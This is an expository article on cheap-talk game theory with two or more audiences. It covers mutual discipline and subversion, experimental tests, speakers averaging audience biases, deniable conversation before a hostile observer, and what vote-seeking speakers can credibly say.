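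A parliament that works this out will answer secrecy with 0.7. The minister then prefers secrecy only for shortfalls between 0.6 and 0.8, so parliament answers it with 0.8, and the reasoning continues until parliament takes secrecy to mean the largest possible shortfall. She therefore publishes in every other case, and parliament always learns the exact figure. If her words were unverifiable, she could convey only "low" or "high".

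Full disclosure depends on parliament knowing that a minister has the accounts. If they might be unfinished, or if a law might forbid her to release them, parliament cannot tell whether she is unwilling or unable to publish, so some ministers who could publish can stay silent and be mistaken for those who can't. A candidate who refuses to release her tax returns is in a weaker position, because voters know that she has them. Secrecy also works on an audience that doesn't ask why the speaker is silent. Lehrer's research on German parties found that voters tend to notice silence and often miss empty phrases, so a politician with something to hide may do better by talking.

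## Does a second audience make a speaker more honest or less?

The finance minister spoke only to parliament, but budget reports have other readers, such as the investors who lend to the government. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study how a second audience affects a speaker's honesty when both audiences hear the same words. Their model has two states, and each of the two audiences chooses between two actions.

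One of their examples is a firm that deals with a rating agency and a union. The firm knows whether its profits are high (state 1) or low (state 2). The agency must give the firm's bonds a high or low rating, and the union must make a large or modest wage demand. Each wants its choice to fit the firm's true profits, and neither cares what the other does. The firm's statement about its profits is cheap talk.

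Four numbers describe the firm's interests. In state 1, v1 is how much better off the firm is when the agency knows the truth than when it wrongly believes the state is 2. In state 2, v2 is the corresponding gain, and w1 and w2 are the firm's gains when the union knows the truth in states 1 and 2. A negative number means the firm prefers that audience to be mistaken in that state. The firm's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences, and its payoff from a mistaken audience is 0.

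Suppose the firm talks to the agency in private and the agency believes it. The truth gives the firm v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2, and a lie gives it 0 in either state. The firm is therefore honest in both states if v1 and v2 are both positive, and the agency has good reason to believe it only then. (If either number is exactly 0, the firm is indifferent between lying and telling the truth in that state.) Similarly, w1 and w2 must both be positive for the firm to be honest in private with the union.

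A public lie misleads both audiences. The firm loses v1 + w1 by lying in state 1 and v2 + w2 by lying in state 2, so public honesty is an equilibrium when neither sum is negative. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Sums | Honesty possible in private | Honesty possible in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | With both | Yes |
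| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | With neither | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | With the first | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | With the first | No |
| No communication | 3, −1 | 2, −2 | 5, −3 | With neither | No |

### Two temptations that cancel out

The firm's situation can be a case of mutual discipline. The firm always wants a high rating from the agency and a modest wage demand from the union. In private, it would tell the agency that profits are high and the union that they are low, whatever the truth, so neither would learn anything.

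In the second row of the table, a high rating is worth 3 to a profitable firm, which wants to borrow and expand, but only 1 to an unprofitable one. A modest wage demand is worth 1 to the profitable firm and 3 to the unprofitable one, which might otherwise go bankrupt. An unprofitable firm that publicly claims high profits gains 1 from the better rating but loses 3 from the higher wage demand. A profitable firm that publicly claims low profits gains 1 from the lower wage demand but loses 3 from the worse rating. Since neither firm benefits from lying publicly, both audiences can believe a public statement, even though neither could believe the same statement made in private.

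The firm will be honest in public only if the audience that matters more to it changes with its profits. Wanting to lie to the two audiences in opposite directions is not enough. If a high rating were always worth 2 and a modest wage demand always worth 1, the firm would claim high profits in public whatever its profits were. Farrell and Gibbons also mention a politician who faces liberal and conservative constituents, and the same condition applies to him.

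### One honest relationship and one dishonest one

The remaining cases are easier to see in a military example. A general knows whether her army will land on the northern or southern beach. She wants her ally to know, so that he can send ships to the right place, but she doesn't want the enemy to know. She can speak only on an open radio channel.

Suppose a speaker broadcasts to an ally and an enemy, and the ally's help is worth 3 to her while the enemy's ignorance is worth 1. If she lies, the enemy defends the wrong beach, but the ally's ships also go to the wrong place, so she loses 3 to gain 1. She therefore tells the truth, and the enemy can rely on it, an outcome called one-sided discipline. If the ally's help is worth 1 and the enemy's ignorance is worth 2, she would gain by misleading both. The ally knows this and ignores the broadcast, although he could have trusted the same words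 in private. This loss of trust is called subversion.

Farrell and Gibbons apply the same reasoning to a firm whose public statements reach both investors and a rival deciding whether to enter its market. The firm would always try to discourage the rival, but it can be honest with investors in private. If investors matter more to the firm, the rival can learn something from its public statements. If keeping the rival out matters more, investors can no longer believe those statements.

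Their other examples of subversion are letters of recommendation and summit meetings. The writer of a letter may be less frank if the candidate will read it, and heads of state who negotiate in public may posture for voters at home. This helps explain why both kinds of communication are usually private.

A second audience does not make a speaker more honest when the speaker would tell it the same lie. A company that wants both investors and customers to think its new product works will say it does, in private and in public. In the last row of the table, the lie in state 2 is worth 1 with one audience, 2 with the other and 3 with both.

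### Can two honest relationships spoil each other?

In this model, a speaker who can be honest with each audience alone can always be honest with both together. If v1 and w1 are both positive, so is their sum, and the same is true of v2 and w2. A public lie gives the speaker only what she could get by lying to each audience separately, and by assumption neither of those lies benefits her.

McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), extends the model to three states. If the speaker can be completely honest with each audience in private, complete honesty is still possible in public, but the same guarantee does not hold for partial honesty. McLean's example is a person who presents a plan to two sponsors who share its aim but disagree about how to carry it out.

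Suppose a charity director has chosen plan 1, 2 or 3. One sponsor dislikes plan 3 and the other dislikes plan 1. For each sponsor who correctly guesses the plan, the director gains 1 if that sponsor accepts it and loses 2 if that sponsor dislikes it. A sponsor who has ruled out only plan 1 or only plan 3 guesses plan 2, and one who has ruled out only plan 2 guesses plan 3.

In private, the director can truthfully tell the sponsor who dislikes plan 3 whether she has chosen plan 1. If she has chosen plan 3, she says only that she hasn't chosen plan 1, and the sponsor prepares for plan 2. She can likewise tell the other sponsor whether she has chosen plan 3.

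In public, admitting to plan 1 or plan 3 gains the director 1 with one sponsor and loses her 2 with the other, so she would rather mislead both. She can't credibly say whether she has chosen plan 2 either. If she said she hadn't, both sponsors would prepare for plan 3, and a director who had chosen plan 3 would claim plan 2 to avoid losing 1. The sponsors therefore learn nothing from her public statements, although each could learn something from her in private. McLean calls this mutual subversion.

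A weaker form of the reassuring result holds when the state and the audiences' actions can take any value on a scale. Goltsman and Pavlov find that a speaker who can say something informative to each audience in private can also say something informative in public.

McLean also adds a third audience to the two-state model. An incumbent politician might gain 3 by misleading voters, while honesty is worth 2 with foreign investors and 2 with the European Union. Neither of these two audiences alone would keep the politician honest, but together they would.

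### Why a speaker might prefer silence

Honesty may be possible in public and still not happen. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees, Carla or David, will get a promotion. Each must decide now whether to stay or take another job. Staying is better by 3 for an employee who will be promoted, and leaving is better by 1 for one who won't. An employee who is told nothing therefore stays if the chance of promotion is at least one in four.

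The boss wants both Carla and David to stay. Keeping whichever of them will be promoted is worth 3 to her, and keeping the other is worth 1. These numbers come from the case of mutual discipline, with Carla's promotion as state 1 and David's as state 2. In private, the boss would tell each employee that the job was theirs, so neither would believe her. At a joint meeting they could believe her, because if she named the wrong person, she would lose her future manager and keep only the other employee.

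If she tells the truth there, one employee leaves and her payoff is 3 − 1 = 2. If she says nothing and each employee thinks the chance of being chosen is one half, both stay and she gets 3. So although she could be honest, she does better by staying silent, whichever employee she has chosen.

Silence works for the boss because Carla acts as if she will get the job and David acts as if he will. Staying is rational for both, since each would regret leaving just before a promotion more than staying in vain. But the boss's silence leaves both worse off. With even chances, each expects a payoff of 1.5 from staying without knowing and 2 from an honest announcement. Farrell and Gibbons mention a similar case in which a government knows which of two neighborhoods a new highway will run through and wants the residents of both to keep investing in their homes.

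The advantage of silence depends on what each employee does by default. Suppose the employee who won't be promoted would gain 3 by leaving for a good job elsewhere, while the one who will be promoted would gain only 1 by staying. If each is equally likely to be promoted, both now leave when the boss says nothing. She loses her future manager as well as the other employee, so her payoff is −1 instead of 2, and she would do better to call a meeting.

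Now suppose the stakes are the original ones and both employees think Carla has a 90 percent chance of promotion. If the boss says nothing, Carla stays and David leaves, just as if the boss had announced Carla's promotion. If the boss has chosen Carla, she therefore does equally well by staying silent. If she has chosen David, she loses him and gets 0 by staying silent, but gets 2 by announcing his promotion. She would therefore speak up, and the employees could believe her because she would gain nothing by naming David falsely.

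Farrell and Gibbons prove in general that a speaker never does better by hiding the truth if both audiences would react to silence as if the same state held, because one of the two honest messages then always produces the same reactions as silence. They expect such a speaker to be honest wherever honesty is possible. She would speak publicly under mutual discipline and, under subversion, privately to the audience that can trust her.

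The general on the open radio channel is between these extremes. Suppose that without any broadcast the ally sends his ships north and the enemy defends the south, where its capital is. If the landing is in the north, the general gets 3 from silence and 2 from telling the truth. If the landing is in the south, she gets −1 from silence, so she prefers to speak. But if she is silent only before a northern landing, the enemy will learn that silence means north. She would benefit from a rule of always staying silent if she could adopt it before choosing a beach and a northern landing were more than 75 percent likely.

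The boss prefers silence in both states, so her refusal to speak reveals nothing. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that such a speaker may refuse to speak in public but be willing to make statements in private, where her words are necessarily meaningless. For example, a boss might avoid joint meetings but privately assure each employee of a bright future. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what an audience should infer when a speaker's choice between public and private talk depends on what she knows. McLean finds that with three states, a speaker can sometimes gain by basing this choice on what she knows.

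### Testing the five cases in a laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) reports a test of the model with 48 students at Princeton University. In each round, the computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the speaker, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". The audience saw the message and chose one of two actions. Everyone knew the payoffs, and the computer assigned new partners and roles in every round.

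The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, with six different sets of payoffs. The table gives the speaker's gain, in points, from an audience that knows the truth. The right-hand columns show how often speakers told the truth and how often audiences acted as if they believed the message. In theory, when honesty isn't an equilibrium, the message is unrelated to the coin and the audience ignores it, so both figures should be 50 percent.

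| Speaker's gain if the coin shows heads, tails | Honesty possible? | Told the truth | Believed the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | Yes | 97% | 97% |
| 25, 25 | Yes | 96% | 97% |
| −15, −15 | No | 72% | 56% |
| −20, −20 | No | 63% | 57% |
| −10, 20 | No | 43% | 81% |
| 20, −10 | No | 63% | 85% |

Speakers were more honest than predicted in three of the four games of conflict, as in earlier experiments with one audience. Audiences were too trusting when the speaker wanted to deceive them after only one result of the coin toss. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that this kind of conflict is harder to notice. Some students may have looked only at the payoffs for heads, which would explain why speakers lied more when the conflict arose after heads than when it arose after tails.

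The students then played 20 rounds in groups of three. Each game combined two of the earlier ones, with the same message going to both audiences. Battaglini and Makarov could therefore compare how speakers behaved with one audience and with two.

| Case | Gain with audience A | Gain with audience B | Told the truth | A believed | B believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 100% | 98% | 97% |
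| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | 56% | 55% | 70% |

In the mutual discipline case, speakers told the truth 43 percent of the time to one audience alone, 63 percent to the other alone, and 94 percent to both together. Comparing public talk with each of the two private conversations in all five cases gives ten comparisons, and in every one the model correctly predicted whether and how speakers' honesty would change.

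The audiences behaved as predicted in eight of the ten comparisons. One of the two exceptions is minor, because Audience B in the mutual discipline game already believed 85 percent of messages in private, so its trust had little room to rise.

The other exception is audience B in the game of one-sided discipline. Speakers told the truth 92 percent of the time because they had so much to gain from audience A, but audience B acted on the message only 17 percent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students considered only their own conflict with the speaker and ignored audience A. That can't be the whole explanation, because audiences with the same payoffs had believed the message 56 percent of the time in private. Most of the students in this role did the opposite of what the message implied, as if they were sure that the speaker was lying.

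Audience A did much the same in the subversion game. Its trust fell from 97 percent in private to 22 percent in public, which Battaglini and Makarov count as a successful prediction because trust was supposed to fall. But they predicted that the audience would ignore the message, and most of these students took it to mean the opposite. Speakers told the truth 80 percent of the time, so an audience that believed every message would have chosen correctly in four rounds out of five. In this game, adding a second audience reduced the speaker's honesty less than it reduced the first audience's trust in her.

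In groups of three, both speakers and audiences moved closer to the predictions as the rounds went on, but pairs showed no significant learning. Audiences improved fastest in the games where their own relationship with the speaker suggested one thing and the combined payoffs another. Speakers seemed to pay more attention to audience A at first, which may be why they were so honest in the subversion game. *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014), the published version of the study, adds that some students were consistently truthful as speakers and trusting as audiences.

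The experiment didn't test the boss's preference for silence. Speakers had to say "Heads" or "Tails". In the game of mutual discipline, the coin was fair and the stakes were equal, so neither audience had a reason to prefer one action over the other if it learned nothing.

### Other experiments with two audiences

Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that speaking in public makes speakers more honest, but the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. They used a level-k model, which ranks people by how many steps ahead they reason about what others will do. The same people reasoned fewer steps ahead when they spoke to two audiences in public than when they spoke in private. In private, they reasoned further ahead with two audiences than with one. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in working out how one message will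 affect two audiences than in having two audiences.

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, neither audience cares what the other does. Li and Peeters (2016) dropped this assumption in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, an experiment with 216 students in Maastricht. The speaker played a firm that knew whether its market was small, medium or large, and the two audiences played rivals deciding whether to enter. A small market had room for no rivals, a medium market for one, and a large market for both. The speaker always wanted to keep both rivals out, and so had reason to tell both the same lie. The only equilibrium is therefore babbling, in which the speaker's messages convey no information, just as if there were no communication.

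The messages nevertheless carried some information. Speakers announced a large market 19 percent of the time when it was large and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't. Since the three sizes were equally likely, about half of these announcements were true, compared with one third if speakers had made them at random. The rivals were also more likely to enter when the speaker announced a larger market.

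But this hardly improved the results. The efficient number of rivals entered in 34 percent of rounds with messages, 32 percent of rounds without messages and 80 percent of rounds in which the rivals knew the size of the market. Li and Peeters suggest that the rivals may have been too cautious to make full use of what they had learned.

When audiences affect each other, they can also be better off knowing less. In *Ignorance is bliss*, Agranov and Schotter asked two players to choose, without communicating, between the Empire State Building and the less famous AXA building as a meeting place. Their earnings depended on a number x, which was equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. If x was 1, 2 or 3, both earned nothing when they chose different places. Only an announcer knew x, and the announcer earned the sum of what the players earned.

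If x was 1, the first player earned 5 and the second earned 8 at the Empire State Building, and these payoffs were swapped at the other building. If x was 3, they earned 13 and 10 at the Empire State Building and 10 and 13 at the other. Players who knew the exact number therefore disagreed about where to meet. If the announcer said only that x was 1, 2 or 3, each player could expect 9 at either building, so they had no reason to disagree and could both choose the famous one.

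Agranov and Schotter based the design on an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in which two people each chose between a famous and a less famous building in Chicago. When meeting at either building earned each player 5, they met 82 percent of the time. When one player earned 5.1 and the other 5, and the building determined which player earned more, they met only 52 percent of the time.

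When a computer made the announcements, players met significantly more often if it gave the range than if it gave the exact number. The vague words "low" and "high" worked almost as well once players had learned what they meant. When students made the announcements, 40 percent chose to be vague in one version of the game and 58 percent in another that gave them more freedom in wording. The students had no wish to mislead anyone, and both audiences gained from the vagueness.

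## How much detail survives when audiences disagree by degrees?

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker tells her audiences either everything or nothing, because there are only two states. Goltsman and Pavlov put two audiences into the finance minister's setting, where a speaker can also reveal part of what she knows.

Suppose the minister reports the shortfall θ to two regional governments, and each sets its own tax rise. She wants both to choose θ. The regions want θ + b1 and θ + b2, and neither cares what the other does. Losses are again squared distances, and the minister's loss is the sum of her losses from the two regions.

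Goltsman and Pavlov prove that if she writes to each region privately, she can tell each one exactly as much as she could if the other didn't exist. A region with a bias of 1/4 or more therefore learns nothing from her letters.

### One audience with the average bias

When both regions hear the same report, they form the same estimate of the shortfall. Call it e. They then set tax rises of e + b1 and e + b2, and the minister's loss is

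(e + b1 − θ)² + (e + b2 − θ)² = 2(e + b − θ)² + (b1 − b2)²/2

where b is the average of b1 and b2. Nothing she says can change the last term, so she chooses her words as if she faced a single audience with bias b. The number of messages she can credibly use and the cutoffs between them are the same as for that audience.

Suppose a lenient region has a bias of −1/2 and a strict region a bias of +1/2. In private, she can tell neither of them anything. In public, the average bias is 0 and she can report the exact figure. If both regions believe her and she overstates the shortfall by 0.1, the lenient region's tax rise moves closer to what she wants, and her loss from that region falls from 0.25 to 0.16. But her loss from the strict region rises from 0.25 to 0.36, so she is worse off by 0.02 overall. Understating it by 0.1 would also leave her worse off by 0.02.

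The two regions disagree as much after the report as before it, and each sets the tax rise it wants. The minister's loss is 0.5. It would have been 0.67 if she had told them nothing. Biases of −5 and +5 would also allow her to report the exact figure.

If a neutral region with a bias of 0 replaces the lenient one, the minister can tell it the exact figure in private, while the strict region still learns nothing. In public, the average bias is 1/4, so neither region learns anything. This is a case of subversion. It occurs even though the neutral and strict regions are closer to each other than the lenient and strict ones were, so public honesty depends on whether the audiences' biases balance around the speaker, not on how far apart the audiences are.

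For two audiences that matter equally, Goltsman and Pavlov prove the averaging result for any loss that grows at an increasing rate with distance. Without that condition, the result can fail. Suppose the minister's loss were the square root of the distance. An honest report to the lenient and strict regions would give her a loss of about 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. If she overstated the shortfall by 0.5, the lenient region would do exactly what she wanted and the strict one would be one unit away, for a total loss of 1. She would therefore rather satisfy one region completely than disappoint both a little, so the regions could not believe an exact figure.

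### When one audience matters more

The minister may care more about one region, perhaps because more people live there. With squared losses, she then acts as if she faced one audience whose bias is the weighted average of the regions' biases. The table gives the results for the lenient and strict regions.

| Weight on lenient, strict region | Average bias | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Each region's average loss |
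|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | Exact figure | none | 0 |
| 0.52, 0.48 | −0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | −0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | −0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With weights of 0.6 on the lenient region and 0.4 on the strict one, the minister would overstate the shortfall by 0.1 if both regions believed her, to push up the lenient region's tax. She can still credibly say whether the shortfall is below or above 0.3, which is more than she could tell either region in private. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, she cares so much about the lenient region that she can no longer credibly say anything about the shortfall.

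Exact reports require perfect balance, but a small imbalance does little harm. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48, she has only five messages, yet the regions' average loss is less than a tenth of what it would be if they learned nothing. More extreme audiences leave less room for imbalance. With biases of −2 and +2, she can say something informative only if each region's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

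The weighted average is exact only for squared losses. If the minister's loss were the cube of the distance and the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, she would want to overstate an exact figure by about 0.05 instead of 0.1, because a cubed loss makes her more reluctant to push the strict region further away.

In an earlier version of their paper, Goltsman and Pavlov use the same weights for any number of audiences, and the algebra doesn't change. Suppose a speaker addresses 100 listeners who matter equally, 40 with a bias of −1, 20 with a bias of 0 and 40 with a bias of +1. Their average bias is 0, so she can tell them the exact state. If ten of them moved from +1 to −1, the average would be −0.2, and she could say only whether the state was below or above 0.1.

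These results assume that the speaker wants every audience to act on the true state. The minister wants taxes to rise one for one with the shortfall. Her preferred tax differs from each region's only by a fixed amount, so any false report that brings one region closer to her wishes takes the other further away. If she wanted the highest possible taxes in both regions whatever the shortfall, she would always report the largest shortfall, and no average of the regions' biases would make her believable. Politicians who mainly want votes may not care whether voters act on the truth, so the averaging result does not automatically apply to them.

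### One listener of unknown leanings

Goltsman and Pavlov remark that the same mathematics describes a speaker with a single audience whose bias she doesn't know. Suppose an official who wants to know the shortfall writes to the minister anonymously, and is equally likely to come from the lenient or the strict region. The minister's expected loss from any answer is the average of her losses from the two regions, so she chooses her answer as she would choose a public report. She can therefore give the exact figure, and the official can believe it.

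If the official signs the letter, this trust disappears. The minister knows she faces a bias of −1/2 or +1/2, and the official knows the minister would misstate the figure to correct for it. Partial knowledge can be enough. With squared losses, the probabilities replace the weights, so if the wording of the letter makes it 75 percent likely that the writer is from the lenient region, the minister can no longer say anything informative.

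This assumes that the official knows how much the minister has guessed. An official from the lenient region who wrongly believed himself anonymous would trust her answer. She could then overstate the shortfall by 0.5 and get exactly the tax rise she wanted.

### Public messages, private messages or both

With squared losses, the minister's expected loss is the sum of the two regions' average losses plus the constant b1² + b2². So before she learns the shortfall, she prefers whichever way of communicating gives the two regions the smallest total average loss.

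Suppose one region is neutral and the other has a bias between 1/4 and 1/2. With private messages, the neutral region learns everything and the other learns nothing, for a total loss of 0.083. With a public message, both learn only whether the shortfall is above or below a cutoff. If the second region's bias is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.9, so they learn little and the total loss is 0.122. If its bias is just above 1/4, the cutoff is near 0.75 and the total loss is about 0.073. Within this range, the public message is better when the bias is below about 0.29, and private messages are better above that. When the bias is below 1/4, the second region can also learn something in private, and the better option keeps changing as the bias falls.

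Goltsman and Pavlov find that private talk is at least as good for the speaker as public talk when the audiences' average bias is large. When the average is small, public talk is better if the audiences are far apart, but either may be better if they are similar.

A speaker can also combine public and private messages. Suppose the biases are 0 and 1/4. The minister publicly announces "low" if the shortfall is below about 0.73 and "high" otherwise. She then privately gives the neutral region the exact figure, but only if she announced "high".

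| Messages | Neutral region's average loss | Other region's average loss | Minister's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | 0 | 0.083 | −0.146 |
| Public only | 0.036 | 0.036 | −0.135 |
| Public and private | 0.033 | 0.034 | −0.129 |

The other region wants a tax rise 0.25 above the one the minister prefers, so she is tempted to say "low" when the shortfall is high. Private letters alone couldn't prevent this, because she could write "low" to that region and give the neutral one the exact figure. A false public announcement of "low" would also prevent her from informing the neutral region. At a shortfall of 0.73, that loss exactly offsets her gain from the other region's lower tax.

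The arrangement works only if the minister and the neutral region do not talk after she says "low", although they agree about everything and would both gain from an exact figure. If the neutral region expected to learn the figure in every case, the minister would lose nothing by falsely saying "low", and the other region would stop believing her. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that some readers may find this silence unnatural. The neutral region would do better if the minister sent only private letters, so only the minister and the other region gain from the arrangement.

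Combining public and private messages can help even when neither kind works alone. Goltsman and Pavlov give the example of a firm with a lender and many shareholders. Both audiences have a bias of 1/4, so the firm would like each to think business conditions are worse than they are. Conditions range from 0 to 1, and the firm meets the lender only when conditions are below about 0.02 or above about 0.93. At the meeting, it tells the lender which of the two is true. The shareholders learn only whether a meeting took place.

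Without a meeting, both audiences respond with an action of 0.73. A firm in average condition could call a meeting and claim that business was terrible, and the lender would respond with 0.26. But the shareholders know that most meetings follow good news, so they would respond with 0.99, and the firm would be worse off overall. This deters the firm from lying, and its expected loss falls from 0.292 to 0.266.

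Private talk can beat public talk in these examples because each audience makes its own decision. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study a project that goes ahead only if the person in charge proposes it and enough of the other participants accept. She can run a test to learn about the project and then report on it by cheap talk. Public messages let her reach every outcome that private messages do. In a version with linear payoffs, public messages are strictly better only when two participants are her allies but conflict with each other. The difference from Goltsman and Pavlov's result may come from the single joint decision, which leaves less to gain from telling people different things. Another difference is that she can choose what her test reveals, whereas the minister already knows the shortfall.

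### Listeners who only overhear

Some listeners take no action, but the speaker cares what they think. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (Tang and Ogaku, 2025) extends the averaging of biases to such witnesses. In the model, the biases come from a network of social ties, each with a value between 0 and 1. One person's bias toward another depends on how much value would be lost if the other were absent.

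In a conversation between two people whose tie has a value of 0.08, the speaker's bias is 0.08 and she can use three messages. If a third person listens and all three are connected through one of them, the average bias rises to 0.08 + 0.08², or about 0.086, and she can use only two. Tang and Ogaku prove that a single witness in such a group never makes speech more precise, whichever of the three is best connected.

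With several witnesses, however, adding more makes speech more direct if the best-connected person is a witness and ties are worth less than 0.6. All the biases in this model point in the same direction, so a witness cannot balance the listener's bias as the lenient region balanced the strict one.

### Deniable talk before a hostile listener

A speaker who wants only some listeners to understand her can use code. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) describes dog whistles, expressions that have a coded, often taboo meaning for an in-group and only a literal meaning for everyone else. If someone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant only the literal words. Like Humphrey's slogan, a dog whistle works only as long as one audience misunderstands the speaker.

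Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025), in *Subversive Conversations*, study a case in which a hostile observer sees and understands every message. Two people with the same interests each know part of what they need for a decision. The observer, whose interests differ from theirs, can object if the conversation shows that the decision probably went against him. The paper proves that the two can often reach the decision they would have made in private without giving the observer grounds to object.

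In an example from their 2021 draft, two managers must decide on a new mine. One knows its economic benefit and the other its environmental cost, and each figure is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1. The managers want the mine if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. The public accepts it only if there is at least an even chance that the benefit is larger.

Of the nine possible combinations, the benefit is larger in three, the benefit and cost are equal in three, and the cost is larger in three. If the public learned only that the managers had approved the mine, the chance that the benefit was larger would be 3 in 6, and it would not object. But if the first manager openly said that the benefit was 0 and the second then approved, the public would know that the benefit and cost were equal, and it would object. Antic and colleagues show that the managers can learn from each other whether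 they want the mine while keeping the public's estimate of that chance at even odds or better whenever they approve it. The public's standard resembles the balance of probabilities that American courts use in civil cases.

The audiences in Farrell and Gibbons's model, like the minister's two regions, know the same things before the speaker talks, so a public message gives them the same beliefs. But a manager who already knows the cost can learn more from a public remark about the benefit than people who don't know the cost.

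Antic and colleagues also identify cases where this is impossible. If the projects on which the two sides disagree outnumber those that both want, the public will object to approving all projects of both kinds. A single expert who knew both figures could then get nothing approved, because the public would know that she would approve every project she liked. Two managers who each know one figure sometimes do better, because they can decide without sharing everything they know. The managers can also fail when the public cares about only one of the figures, even where a single expert would succeed, because they may have too few ways to leave the public in doubt.

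The results suggest that transparency rules have limits. Some institutions require hiring committees to document their reasons and let auditors read their discussions. Antic and colleagues argue that this may not by itself remove a bias toward candidates who resemble the committee's members, since a committee could satisfy the auditors and still choose as it would have in private.

The observer in the model can read everything but cannot set the rules of the discussion, such as how long it lasts or when the members must vote. In the simplest version, with any conflict of interest short of the most extreme, the two members need at least three rounds to reach their preferred decision deniably. Requiring the second speaker to decide would therefore prevent this, but it could also prevent useful exchanges. In the mining example, the managers reject every mine whose cost exceeds its benefit, and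 the public agrees, though neither manager could identify all these mines alone.

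## What can a speaker who wants only approval credibly say?

Unlike the finance minister, a candidate who wants only votes doesn't care whether her audiences act on the truth. She wants every voter's support whatever the facts are, so economists call her payoff state-independent. What she can credibly say depends on how the support of different groups counts toward her success.

Suppose a governor knows which of two towns, Ashton or Belford, a reform will favor. The towns don't know, but both assign probability p to its favoring Ashton. Ashton's support for the governor is p and Belford's is 1 − p. She gets 1 from Ashton and 0 from Belford if both towns are sure that the reform favors Ashton, and 1/2 from each if they think the odds are even. Her statements are cheap talk, and both towns hear them.

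| What counts for the governor | Payoff at belief p | If the towns know the truth | If they stay at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average with weights of 0.6 on Ashton, 0.4 on Belford | 0.4 + 0.2p | 0.6 or 0.4 | 1/2 |
| The weaker town's support | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 0 | 1/2 |
| The stronger town's support | the larger of p and 1 − p | 1 | 1/2 |

If the speaker gives the two towns' approval equal weight, whatever she gains in one she loses in the other. She has no reason to lie, so the towns can believe her, but she has no reason to tell the truth either. She could just as well name a town by tossing a coin, and the towns would then be right to ignore her.

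If the speaker gives Ashton's approval more weight than the other town's, she gains whenever the towns think it more likely that the reform favors Ashton, so she always says that it does. The towns know this and learn nothing from her. The result is the same whether the weight on Ashton is 0.51 or 0.6.

If both towns must approve the reform, for example, the governor's payoff depends on the less supportive town, and she does best by saying nothing. Telling the truth is also an equilibrium, because her payoff is 0 whichever town she says the reform favors, but she would switch to any statement that left the towns in doubt. If she needs only one town, her payoff depends on the more supportive one, and telling the truth gives her 1 whichever town the reform favors. She therefore has no reason to lie, and she does better by telling the truth than by saying nothing.

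The even balance in the first row also depends on support rising in proportion to belief. If each town's support were the square root of its belief, average support would be 0.71 with both towns at even odds and 0.5 when she tells the truth, so she would prefer silence. If support were the square of belief, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.5, and she would prefer to tell the truth.

The conditions that Farrell and Gibbons give for public honesty lead to the same result. Let Ashton's full support be worth v to the governor and Belford's w. If the reform favors Ashton, telling the truth rather than lying gains her v in Ashton and loses her w in Belford, a net gain of v − w. If it favors Belford, the net gain is w − v. Honesty requires that neither be negative, so v must equal w. A pure vote-seeker's stakes, unlike those of the firm that faced a rating agency and a union, don't change with the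 facts, so a second audience can at best make her indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

### Every message must pay the same

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study speakers of this kind in general. They start from the observation that every message a speaker uses in equilibrium must give her the same payoff. If one gave her a higher payoff, she would send it whatever the facts were, and it would no longer be informative.

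The consequences can be shown on a graph with a curve that plots the governor's payoff against the towns' belief p. Suppose she uses two messages, one that raises p and one that lowers it. If the towns interpret her correctly, the two resulting beliefs average out to their original belief. Both must give her the same payoff, so the line joining the two points on the curve must be horizontal. The line's height is her payoff from talking, and the curve's height at the original belief is her payoff from silence.

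A speaker who wants only approval can credibly choose between messages only if each earns her the same approval. With unequal weights on the two towns' support, her approval plotted against the towns' shared belief is a sloping straight line. No two beliefs earn her the same approval, so she can't credibly say anything. With equal weights, the line is flat and any message is credible. When the weaker town's support counts, the curve is a tent that peaks at even odds, and informative messages can only lower her approval. When the stronger town's support counts, the curve is a V. She then does best by revealing the truth, because her approval is equally high at the two top corners, where the towns know the truth.

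Now suppose the governor again needs only one town, but Ashton is larger, so its full support is worth 3 and Belford's is worth 2. If the towns believed her, she would always name Ashton. She can restore some credibility by making that message less reliable. Suppose the reform is equally likely to favor either town, and she names Ashton whenever it favors Ashton and half the time when it favors Belford. "Ashton" is then true two times out of three, so Ashton's support is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2. "Belford" is always true, so it also gets her 2. She therefore has no reason to depart from this pattern, and silence would get her only 1.5.

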